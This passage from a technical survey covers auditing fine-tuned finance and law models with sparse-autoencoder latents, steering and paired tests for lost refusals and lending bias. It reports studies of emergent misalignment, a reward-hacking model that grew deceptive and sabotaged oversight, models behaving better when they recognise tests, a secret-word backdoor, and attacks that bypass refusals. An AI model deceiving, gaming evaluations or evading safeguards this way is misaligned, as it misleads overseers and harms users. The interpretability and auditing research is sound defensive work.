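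Two further experiments used steering to correct errors. During the 2008 financial crisis, the model expected the three-month Treasury bill rate to rise, while professional forecasters expected it to fall. Strengthening a latent for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower interest rates, reversed the model's forecast. The researchers already knew the direction of the error when they chose this latent, so the result doesn't show that they could have found the error from the latents. In the other experiment, the model classified 67.6% of 2.1 million Reuters news alerts as positive. Weakening a latent for positive sentiment gradually lowered this share to 58.4%, whereas prompting the model to be less optimistic cut it almost to zero.

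### Prediction and explanation

Latents can also serve as inputs to a separate statistical model. If that model predicts well, the latents contain useful information. Their names could still be wrong, though, and the language model may not use these latents in its own answers.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues used their 7,278 latents to predict stock returns from overnight news. A portfolio that bought the most promising fifth of stocks and bet against the least promising fifth had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 5.22, compared with 3.67 using ordinary activations from the model's final layer. The predictions got the direction of a stock's return right 51.45% of the time with latents and 50.90% with the ordinary activations. Some of this improvement may come from the choice of layer, because the latents come from a middle layer and the ordinary activations from the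 last one.

In *SAE-FiRE*, Zhang, Liu and Du (2025) predicted earnings surprises, which occur when a company's earnings differ markedly from analysts' forecasts. They summed each latent's values over the transcript of a company's call with investors, kept the 1,500 latents that best separated positive from negative surprises, and trained a simple classifier on them. With Gemma 2 2B, the classifier had an AUC of 0.657. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored 0.628 when it used only the model's activation at the last token. The gain is small, and using every token instead of only the last may account for much of it.

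Zhang and colleagues looked up the labels of the most important latents only after training. Some labels were plausible, such as legal terms in contracts and references to monetary values, while others concerned urban environments or scientific measurements. The researchers consider all of them relevant to corporate earnings, but a search for predictive latents also finds accidental patterns, and almost any label can seem relevant in hindsight. They add that their dictionaries were built for general language and that training them on financial text might improve the results.

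A study of stock prices shows that such readings can be badly misleading. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model that reads market data instead of language. At first, the latents identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. But three of the model's inputs overlapped with the definition of the labels, and the model had been partly trained to predict those labels. Under stricter controls the score fell to 0.398, below the 0.435 of a simple classifier on the raw inputs and above the 0.364 of latents from an untrained model. A bank that tests latents against its own credit grades should make the same two comparisons.

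### Twenty-six factors in trade-secret law

Law allows a more systematic test, because legal researchers had already listed the concepts to look for. CATO, a 1990s system for teaching legal argument, describes trade-secret disputes using 26 factors. Each factor is a typical pattern of facts that favors one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant bribed an employee and weaker if the plaintiff took no security measures. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) looked for all 26 factors in three base models, using public dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents.

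Real cases usually combine several factors, so a language model wrote passages of two to four sentences, each built around one factor. A second model checked the labels and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without. A human check of 220 sampled passages confirmed the labels on 217.

The researchers averaged each latent's value over each passage and used half the passages to find the latents that best identified each factor. They then tested those latents on the other half. The table gives the average AUC over all 26 factors at each model's middle layer.

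| Model | Five random latents | Best single latent | Best five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.551 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.954 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.578 | 0.950 | 0.986 |

When Zhang and Ashley picked the best of three layers for each factor, single latents scored between 0.86 and 1.00. Deception was the easiest factor, scoring at least 0.999 in every model. The use of restricted materials was the hardest. Its best latent in Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.861, and using five latents raised this to 0.970. Choosing the layers using the test passages inflated the scores slightly, but the next-best layer was typically only 0.011 worse.

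Some latents were the best choice for two factors. In Qwen3-1.7B, one latent identified both information that someone could learn by reverse engineering and information that the defendant actually reverse-engineered. If fine-tuning changed this latent, an auditor couldn't tell from the latent alone which concept the training had affected.

Zhang and Ashley also checked whether their choice of latents depended on the particular passages. For Qwen3-8B, they resampled the training passages three times and picked the top five latents again. They measured how far two sets of latents, A and B, overlapped:

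$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of five latents score 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four latents and 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three. For 22 of the 26 factors, the average score reached 0.6, the threshold the researchers had set in advance. For each of the other four, ten further samples together used only eight or nine different latents, and the classifiers still performed well. The choice of latents is therefore fairly stable, at least within one dictionary.

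### Legal concepts or legal wording?

The high scores may simply reflect differences in wording between the passages. Zhang and Ashley also tried a classifier that used no language model, only TF-IDF, which weights each word or pair of words by how often it occurs in a passage and how rare it is in the others. This classifier also separated the passages almost perfectly.

In the study's examples, one passage about missing security measures concerns a genetics company and another a maker of aerospace components, but both mention "a shared drive with no access controls". A latent that responds to this phrase would score well even if the model did not represent whether a plaintiff had protected its secrets. The same procedure generated the training and test passages, so wording that helped in one set would help in the other. The study shows that a few latents can distinguish these passages,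 but not that the models represent the legal concepts separately from the words that usually express them.

A better test would change the facts and keep the wording similar. Suppose a landlord locks a laboratory, while the plaintiff, the company inside, lets every visitor read its secret formula. The passage mentions locks, but the plaintiff took no security measures. Zhang and Ashley propose tests of this kind, as well as tests on full court opinions. They have not yet steered or ablated the latents, so nobody knows whether the models use them to answer legal questions.

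Until someone runs these tests, an auditor should describe changes in such latents cautiously. For example, the auditor could fairly conclude that the tuned model responds less to descriptions of missing access controls, but not that it no longer understands the duty to protect a secret.

### Why general dictionaries miss specialist concepts

Most specialist concepts are rare in general text, so they tend not to get latents of their own, as with rare changes in a crosscoder. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) notes that many highly active latents reflect punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse. Related ideas in one subject are often spread across several neighbouring latents, so a single latent may capture only part of what an auditor is looking for.

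Even very large dictionaries can lack latents for concepts the model knows. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites the case of Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all the London boroughs, although a dictionary with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. For example, a bank might find no latent for cross-default, a clause under which default on one loan counts as default on another, even though the model explains such clauses correctly.

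### Dictionaries for specialist text

One remedy is to train the SAE only on text from the field. O'Neill and colleagues did this for medicine, with about 195,000 clinical questions and answers, or 50 million tokens. They compared their SAEs with general ones of the same size for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - x')}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 when the reconstruction x′ equals the activation x exactly. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general ones. They also had latents for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, and their latents scored higher for interpretability in both automated and human checks.

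A dictionary trained only on contracts would probably describe contracts better, but an auditor also needs to see changes outside the field, and such a dictionary might have no latent for refusal, for example. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a compromise, which is to continue training a general SAE on a small specialist collection. Too much of this training can still damage the general latents.

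Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid that damage by leaving the general SAE unchanged. They run specialist text through it and record the error e = x − x′. A second, smaller SAE reads the same activation x but learns to reproduce the error. Adding its output e′ to the first reconstruction gives

$$x \approx x' + e'$$

The second SAE has 1,024 latents and uses only about five per token, so it adds little for an auditor to read. The table shows the fraction of variance explained on three kinds of text.

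| Text | Qwen2.5 7B: general SAE | Qwen2.5 7B: with second SAE | Llama 3.1 8B: general SAE | Llama 3.1 8B: with second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

On general text, the results changed by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE on UN debates scored higher on the debates, at 0.850, but lowered its score on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. A simpler alternative, adding 1,024 random latents to the general SAE and training only those, matched the new method's 0.774 on UN debates with slightly more latents active. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having extra latents for the subject, regardless of how they are trained.

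Koriagin and colleagues did not test finance or law. Of the domains they tested, UN debates are perhaps the closest in style, and these had the smallest gain for Qwen. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the new latents correspond to concepts a lawyer would recognise. An auditor using this method would need to train the second SAE on errors from both the base and the tuned model, so that it could learn concepts that fine-tuning added.

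### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare the features of a real finance or law model with those of the model it was fine-tuned from. The closest evidence comes from the test on medical fine-tuning and the model organisms trained on risky financial advice, including those in *Delta-Crosscoder*. The gap extends beyond finance and law, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that researchers have made limited use of SAEs to track how a model's representations change during training.

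Research on financial fine-tuning still relies mainly on models' answers and test scores. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial data and found that training on the correct labels alone improved its financial results while leaving its general abilities almost unchanged. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports that financial training pushed a model's summaries towards standard financial narratives, and that extra training on numbers did not necessarily reduce invented figures. Comparing the model's features before and after training might help explain the shift towards standard narratives. For example, it might show that a latent for standard phrases about growth had become active on companies with falling sales.

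Suitable models and tools already exist. Wang, Patel and colleagues released LoRA adapters for a range of financial tasks in *FinLoRA* (2025). *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool, built at Capital One and Northeastern University, that links latents to a text classifier's predictions and errors, although the classifier in its example sorts news articles by topic.

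*LLMs for LLMs* (2025) describes SaulLM-7B, a legal model built on the open model Mistral 7B. Its instruction-tuned version, Saul-7B-Instruct, did badly in Hui and colleagues' tests of professional safeguards. Comparing Saul's features with Mistral's could help show whether legal training weakened its refusals or whether Mistral rarely refused to begin with.

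## Detecting lost safeguards from features

An auditor checking whether legal training weakened Saul's refusals would need to know what a weakened refusal looks like in a model's activations. In a simplified picture, earlier layers detect signs that a request is harmful, a refusal latent activates in the middle layers, and later layers turn that signal into words such as "I can't help with that". Fine-tuning could disrupt any of these steps.

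### Three ways to lose a refusal

Fine-tuning may remove the refusal latent. To check, an auditor can reverse the latent scaling test by fitting the base model's refusal direction to both models' activations on harmful requests. If β_T / β_B, the ratio of the tuned model's coefficient to the base model's, is near 0, little of that direction remains in the tuned model. A crosscoder should also class the latent as base-only, although shrinkage can give the same result when the concept has only weakened.

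The latent may instead remain but have lower values in the fine-tuned model. A frozen SAE measures this directly because it gives each model its own latent value for the same request. A crosscoder's encoder combines both models' activations into a single value, so it can't show the difference this way.

Finally, the latent may keep its usual value but lose its influence on the answer, because later layers no longer respond to it. Only an intervention can reveal this. The auditor adds the refusal direction d with strength s and measures how much the log-odds of refusal change:

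$$E = \frac{\ell(x + s\,d) - \ell(x)}{s}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{p(\text{refuse})}{p(\text{comply})}$$

If E is large in the base model and near zero in the tuned one, fine-tuning has broken the link between the latent and the answer. The invented numbers below show how the three cases might look for requests to hide loan losses from investors.

| Model | Average value of refusal latent | Requests refused | Refused with steering |
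|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.0 | 95% | 99% |
| Tuned, latent gone | 0.1 | 12% | 90% |
| Tuned, latent weaker | 3.0 | 50% | 96% |
| Tuned, latent without effect | 7.9 | 14% | 16% |

An auditor who read only the latent values would pass the last model, which refuses just 14% of the requests. Steering can restore refusals even when the latent is gone, because later layers may still respond to its direction.

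### Refusal latents from chat training

Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found several refusal latents that respond to different things. Latent 70149 is active on requests for harmful instructions. Latent 20384 responds to stereotypes, and its activation reached 47.9 on a message expressing dislike of French people but stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb. Fine-tuning could therefore weaken one kind of refusal without affecting another. The examples concern general harms, so it is unknown whether a request to mislead investors would activate either latent.

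The causal evidence comes from groups of latents that Minder and colleagues tested on general conversations. The most chat-specific group did the most to make the base model's activations work like the chat model's, but this doesn't establish that latent 70149 produces refusals by itself. To test that, an auditor would have to ablate the latent and count the refusals that remain.

Where an auditor measures the latents also matters. About 40% of the tuned-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. When the researchers copied the chat model's activations into the base model at these markers alone, the base model's predictions moved at least as close to the chat model's as when they used the more chat-specific half of the latents. A refusal latent with a value of 60 on one marker and zero on the other 999 tokens of a loan contract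 would average only 0.06, so an auditor should record latent values at the markers separately.

### The persona-feature study

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study by OpenAI researchers, tested individual latents to find out why training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as law and personal finance had made it misaligned far beyond those subjects.

To find the cause, the researchers trained one SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. They applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, on 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. For each latent j, they calculated the change in its average value:

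$$\Delta_j = \bar h_{j,\text{after}} - \bar h_{j,\text{before}}$$

They averaged this change over nine models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the latents by the average. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

Latent 10, the "toxic persona", was the most effective at controlling misalignment. It is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and on prompts that try to bypass safeguards by giving the model a new character to play. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Nine other latents increased more in activation after fine-tuning, so an auditor who looked only at the largest increase would have missed it.

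The toxic persona feature indicates general misconduct and doesn't measure refusal. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal version after the same supervised fine-tuning. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers in fields including law, versions of OpenAI's o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the normal ones. Existing safeguards may therefore offer some protection in training like Harvey's.

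Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, so it does not cover every kind of bad advice. Subtly wrong training data tended to activate a different latent, labeled "understatement", which responds to stories that play down what happened. A bank would have good reason to check that latent, since misleading financial advice often plays down risk.

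### Warning before behaviour changes

The study also gives some of the best evidence that features can reveal a problem before test answers do. The researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. With 5% bad code or health advice, the toxic persona latent was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

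In a separate experiment, a model trained to cheat on programming problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although its toxic persona latent had become more active. On other tests, this model was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

But the researchers already knew which latent to watch, because they had chosen it using visibly misaligned models. When they compared activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the 100 that had increased most. An auditor reading through those 100 might have noticed them, but would still have needed questions that bring out the bad behaviour to confirm their effect. The 5% result also comes from code and health advice, so the threshold could be different for legal or financial data.

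Repairing the model misaligned by training on insecure code took very little data. Training it for 35 steps on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and using correct health advice instead for the same number of steps reduced it to 0.5%. The paper gives the amount of data as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, but 35 steps of four examples each would be 140. Some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

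The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A lender that repaired its model with general good advice could likewise restore the model's general behavior but leave it recommending reckless loans. Auditors therefore need to test the repaired model separately on the subject that caused the problem.

### Protective latents that become weaker

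The persona study concentrated on latents that increased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 that decreased most. The latent with the largest decrease is associated with clear, practical explanations and is especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Steering with it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model while keeping incoherent answers below 1%. One of the ten most effective latents for repair responds to formal documents full of legal, financial and regulatory terms, so a finance or law audit might come across it.

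Steering the original model against these latents often had little effect, even when steering misaligned models towards them repaired those models. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, while the persona latents drive it. A drop in a protective latent therefore gives an auditor reason to test the model's behaviour, but isn't enough to report a lost safeguard.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found a similar pattern in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). For medical, legal and security advice, they trained one version of each model on good answers and another on subtly harmful ones. After the harmful legal training, between 17% and 25% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after the good legal training. Comparing the two versions cancels out changes that come from the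 subject alone. A bank could copy this design by training a second model on carefully checked examples.

Latents for refusal, crisis support and the assistant's identity became weaker in the misaligned versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening one such latent, which responds to statements of the assistant's role, cut misaligned answers after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. Similar repairs worked in Qwen and Gemma, and in most cases for the other training subjects too.

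Most of the latents with the largest changes had no evident connection with safety. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 candidates per model by reading the labels, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when strengthened. Latents drawn at random from those with the largest changes almost never did, so labels help to narrow the search. Ranking latents by how much they changed is a poor way to judge which ones are dangerous, because the size of the change did not predict a latent's effect.

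### Counting safety latents

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues used counts instead of steering in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025). They compared Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model, with a version further trained with SimPO, which teaches a model to favor preferred answers over rejected ones. None of the 114,688 latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder belonged to only one of the two models.

They then trained two more crosscoders, one comparing the original pretrained model with the chat model and the other comparing the same pretrained model with the SimPO version. After latent scaling, 113 latents were specific to the chat model and 92 to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus described these latents from their top-activating texts and sorted them into categories. Latents related to safety and content moderation made up 16.07% of those specific to the chat model and 21.35% of those specific to the SimPO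 version, which the paper reports as a 32.8% increase.

These percentages correspond to about 18 of 112 latents and 19 of 89. The count rises by only about one latent, and most of the reported percentage gain comes from the smaller total. Two separately trained crosscoders can easily differ by that much through chance, or because they split the same concept differently. The reported 68.5% fall in latents for detecting invented facts is a drop from about four latents to one.

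Boughorbel and colleagues did not steer or ablate the latents, and they acknowledge that the comparison can't establish what caused differences in performance. They also don't report whether the SimPO version refuses more harmful requests. A supplier that cited a similar percentage as evidence of stronger safeguards would overstate its case, because a safeguard that works through one strong latent could be more reliable than a safeguard spread over 19 weak latents.

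### How Anthropic compares training stages

A developer can also compare versions of a model during training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, compares an early snapshot of the model with the final version. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, says this was the first time the company's safety evaluations had included interpretability tests.

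Anthropic ranked features by how much their activation had increased on several sets of prompts. A feature for refusals and cautious language had the second-largest increase on artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. It was not in the top ten on prompts about financial crimes, where features for harmful how-to requests and for fake or suspicious content ranked near the top. The refusal feature's increase is consistent with stronger safeguards, but Anthropic focused its causal tests on another possibility, that the model had become better at recognising tests.

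The final model took no misaligned actions in 100 of the tempting scenarios, and more than 80% of the time it said that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then steered against features and other directions linked to fiction, fakery and testing. Some of these changes raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8% or 9%, still below the roughly 11% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. Steering against ten random features produced no misaligned actions.

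Recognising the test therefore explains some of the good behaviour, though probably not most of it. Without steering, the same features only weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. Bank validators could face a similar problem if their test requests look staged. A model might refuse an obviously artificial request to falsify accounts but comply when the same request appears in a real email thread.

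Later reports also draw on internal evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a snapshot from late in the model's development, with features such as "security bypass" and "strategic manipulation". Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had modest effects on its behaviour so far. Tests of models' answers remain important. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, also from June, reports some regressions in how the models respond to users discussing suicide and self-harm.

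A bank that fine-tunes its own model could save snapshots and make the same kind of comparison, but a law firm that buys a finished model would need the supplier to make the comparison or hand over the snapshots.

### Restoring refusals in finance and law models

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues tried to repair safeguards directly in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Their method, SPECTRA, starts with the original chat model's refusal direction. At a given layer and token, this is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

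$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The researchers calculate a candidate direction for each of many layers and tokens. They choose one that suppresses refusals of harmful requests when removed and causes refusals of harmless requests when added.

SPECTRA then adds the direction r to the fine-tuned model's weights. For a weight matrix W, the update is

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r\, r^{\top}\,\Pi\, W$$

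where α sets the strength. Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active when the model processes harmful requests. If h = Wx is the original output, the new output is h + βr, with β = α rᵀΠh. A harmful request should give a large β and a strong push towards refusal, while an ordinary question should give a β near zero. The method needs no further training and no examples of legal or financial misconduct.

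The researchers tested it on public finance and law versions of Llama 2 7B and a finance version of Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model failed to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the professional requests, which the researchers filtered to 201 for law and 142 for finance. The last two columns show results under GCG, an attack that adds a specially chosen string of characters to each request.

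| Fine-tuned model | General requests: before | After | Professional requests: before | After | GCG attack: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, law | 0% | 0% | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% | 0% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 0% | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% |

After the repair, the Gemma finance model failed to refuse 10 professional requests, down from about 102. For Llama's finance version, the number fell from about 12 to 10, which could easily be chance. The success rate of one other automated attack on the Gemma model rose slightly, from 8% to 10%.

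The side effects were small. The false refusal rate on 1,000 harmless general instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, and scores on finance and law benchmarks changed by about 3 points or less. But general instructions are an easy test of over-refusal. The study did not test harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as a compliance officer asking how traders conceal losses, which uses much the same vocabulary as a question from someone who wants to conceal them.

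Chhabra and colleagues also don't report how the original chat models handled the professional requests. Gemma's failure rate of 71.8% may be due to financial training, or the original model may already have answered many of these requests. The method strengthened refusals, which is useful either way, but the results don't show how much of that improvement restored safeguards lost in training.

### What had weakened inside the model

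To understand why the repair worked, Chhabra and colleagues examined a medical version of Llama 2. They projected activations onto the refusal direction and measured how well this separated harmful requests from harmless ones:

$$d' = \frac{m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

Here m is the average projection for each group and σ is the pooled standard deviation. The separation was smaller after medical training. The studied layer's contribution along the refusal direction also fell by about a quarter on harmful requests. Almost none of this drop came from changes to that layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have passed it a weaker signal. This is the second form of loss, in which the refusal direction survives but is less active.

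An auditor who compared only the weights of that layer would have found little wrong. Checking only one position can also cause a false alarm, because fine-tuning moved the position where the researchers found the best refusal direction. In the law and finance versions of Llama, it moved from layer 14 to layer 12 and to an earlier token. A weaker refusal signal at the old position may mean only that the signal is now stronger somewhere else.

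A simpler version of the repair, which adds the original model's refusal direction to the medical model, cut the GCG attack's success rate from 31% to 4%. Using the medical model's own refusal direction cut it only to 25%, apparently because that direction distinguished harmful from harmless inputs less well at the last token before the answer. The repair therefore works best with access to the original model, which a firm that buys a closed fine-tuned model may not have.

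### Why an intact refusal latent is not enough

If all refusals depended on a single direction, an auditor could learn a great deal about every safeguard by checking it. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Chhabra and colleagues build on, provide some support for this view. They found that removing one direction from a model's weights reliably bypassed its refusals. However, subtracting one average from another always produces a single direction, even if the model has several mechanisms. That direction may also represent some professional safeguards poorly, because the harmful requests used to find it come from general collections.

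Minder and colleagues' latents suggest that different kinds of request trigger refusal separately. Both findings could be true, since several latents might each detect a different harm and push activations along one shared direction. In that case, fine-tuning could damage the latent that detects securities fraud and leave the shared direction intact. The model would still refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and the refusal latent would look normal on that request.

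The law version of Llama 2's behavior fits this explanation. It refused all 100 general harmful requests but failed to refuse about 34 of the 201 legal ones. The gap may have existed before fine-tuning, since the original model's results on the legal requests are unknown. The gap still shows that a safeguard that works on general requests can fail on professional ones.

An intact latent would be even less reassuring if the model had a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to obey harmful requests that contained three secret words, and without those words the model refused almost normally. Its refusal latents might well have looked normal too, to an auditor whose prompts left the words out.

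For a lender's model, a more convincing test would use pairs of requests with similar wording but different purposes, such as how to hide late payments from investors and how an auditor can detect hidden late payments. The auditor would run both models on the pairs, calculate d′ at several layers and at the markers before the answer, and read the answers. A smaller d′ in the tuned model would suggest that fine-tuning made the two purposes harder to tell apart. Steering and ablation could then show whether the refusal direction still controls the answer to the harmful request, and whether strengthening it also makes the model refuse the legitimate one.

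## Detecting bias introduced by fine-tuning

Paired requests can also reveal bias. Suppose a lender's assistant reads loan applications that include names. An auditor can write two versions of each application that differ only in the name and compare the decisions. If the decisions differ, the model is biased, but the difference alone doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the bias.

### Representing a trait, using it and using it more

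A model represents race if its activations contain information about the applicant's race. An auditor can check this by training a simple classifier to predict race from the activations, or by finding a latent that is active on names common in one racial group. Finding such a representation is weak evidence of bias, since almost any model that processes names will represent the race the names suggest.

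A model uses race if changing the information about race changes the decision while everything relevant to the loan stays the same. To show this, the auditor must run an experiment that changes either the application or the model's activations.

To show that fine-tuning made the model use race more, the auditor has to run the same experiment on the base model. For N pairs of applications, with names from group A in one version and group B in the other, the gap for model M is

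$$g_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_M(\text{deny} \mid a_i) - p_M(\text{deny} \mid b_i)\big]$$

and the effect of fine-tuning is g_T − g_B, the tuned model's gap minus the base model's. Suppose the base model denies 30% of group A and 26% of group B, and the tuned model denies 24% and 15%. Fine-tuning has widened the gap from 4 points to 9, even though both groups now get more loans. A classifier might predict race equally well from both models' activations, so a test of representation would miss the change.

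Postcodes need more care than names because they also carry legitimate information, such as local house prices. The auditor should swap only postcodes for which this information is similar.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) provides evidence that a model can represent a trait without using it. Shan and Mueller ablated SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B that affected its answers about race and gender. The model then matched jobs to groups less stereotypically, but could still tell which group a name suggested. When they chose latents in the same way for a task about education levels, ablation made the bias worse. An auditor therefore can't assume that removing a suspicious latent makes a model fairer.

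### What changing the application reveals

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, provide a useful yardstick for bias in lending. They asked commercial models to assess real US mortgage applications, varying the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants to be approved at the same rate. Eight models showed similar patterns, and gaps also appeared when only a name or city suggested race. Instructing the models to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points.

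Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report the closest before-and-after test in lending in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and made a second version of each, set in a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The prompt included the neighbourhood's minority share but not the applicant's race. The models they tested included Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it fine-tuned for finance. The table covers 15 comparisons, one for each of three minority groups in each of five states.

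| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in denial rates | 12.0 points | 8.8 points |
| Comparisons with significantly more minority denials | 15 | 13 |
| "Collateral" given more often as a reason | 13 | 6 |
| "Insufficient cash" given more often | 0 | 8 |
| "Credit history" given more often | 0 | 7 |

The finance model had a smaller gap in its approval rates, so an audit of those rates alone would have recorded an improvement. But it had new gaps in the reasons it gave, which matter because US fair-lending law requires lenders to explain denials. The applications contained no credit history or cash balances, so the model had no basis for these reasons in the applicant's finances.

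The comparison is imperfect because each model's reasons come only from applications that model denied in both versions, so the two models' reasons concern different applicants. Agarwal and colleagues also used one chat format for every model instead of each model's own, which could have affected the two models differently.

### Equal approvals and a hidden race direction

A model can also pass the name test while representing race strongly. For example, in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.27% of those with typically white names.

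They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions of each application to get a race direction. At some middle layers, adding 40 times this average difference turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white names into denials. Shifting the activations for Black names in the opposite direction had little effect on decisions. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, steering worked best on approvals for applicants with Black names.

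Such strong steering is weak evidence of how Gemma normally decides. The average difference was only about 1% as large as the activation, so adding 40 times that difference shifts the activation by about 40% of its size. Actually changing the name shifts the activations far less, and it left approvals almost unchanged.

The hidden direction may matter more as a weakness that fine-tuning could exploit. Tripathy and Buckmann trained a LoRA correction of 5,888 numbers on 500 pairs, deliberately rewarding denials for Black names, and the model became strongly biased. Ordinary loan data wouldn't reward discrimination so directly, but the experiment shows that a very small correction can make a model use race information it already has, perhaps without creating any tuned-only latents.

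### White-box sensitivity auditing

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, designed a test that keeps steering closer to the model's usual range. It uses dense directions taken directly from the model's activations instead of latents from a sparse dictionary.

The researchers first run texts with different amounts of gendered language, or in different dialects, through the model. They average the activations, giving more weight to texts that the model links strongly with one group, to get a direction v for gender or race. They then remove any gender or race signal already present in an application's activation x and add a controlled amount:

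$$x' = x - \rho\,\hat v + \lambda v, \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and ρ is how far x lies along that direction from a neutral point. They scale v so that λ = −1 and λ = 1 mark the ends of the range seen in separate validation texts. They then test eleven values of λ and fit a straight line to the model's decisions. The slope of this line is the model's sensitivity to the concept. For example, if the chance of a bad credit rating is 20% at λ = −1, 23% at 0 and 26% at 1, the sensitivity is 3 percentage points per unit of λ.

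Cyberey and colleagues tested this on simulated decisions about credit, criminal convictions, university admissions and medical diagnosis. Most models showed little bias in admissions and diagnosis with either steering or changed prompts, so the method doesn't detect bias in every task. The credit task used 1,000 German loan profiles. The table shows how much the chance of a bad credit rating changed for women relative to men, in percentage points. A negative number means men got worse ratings.

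| Model | Stated gender changed | Strongly gendered names | Gender direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

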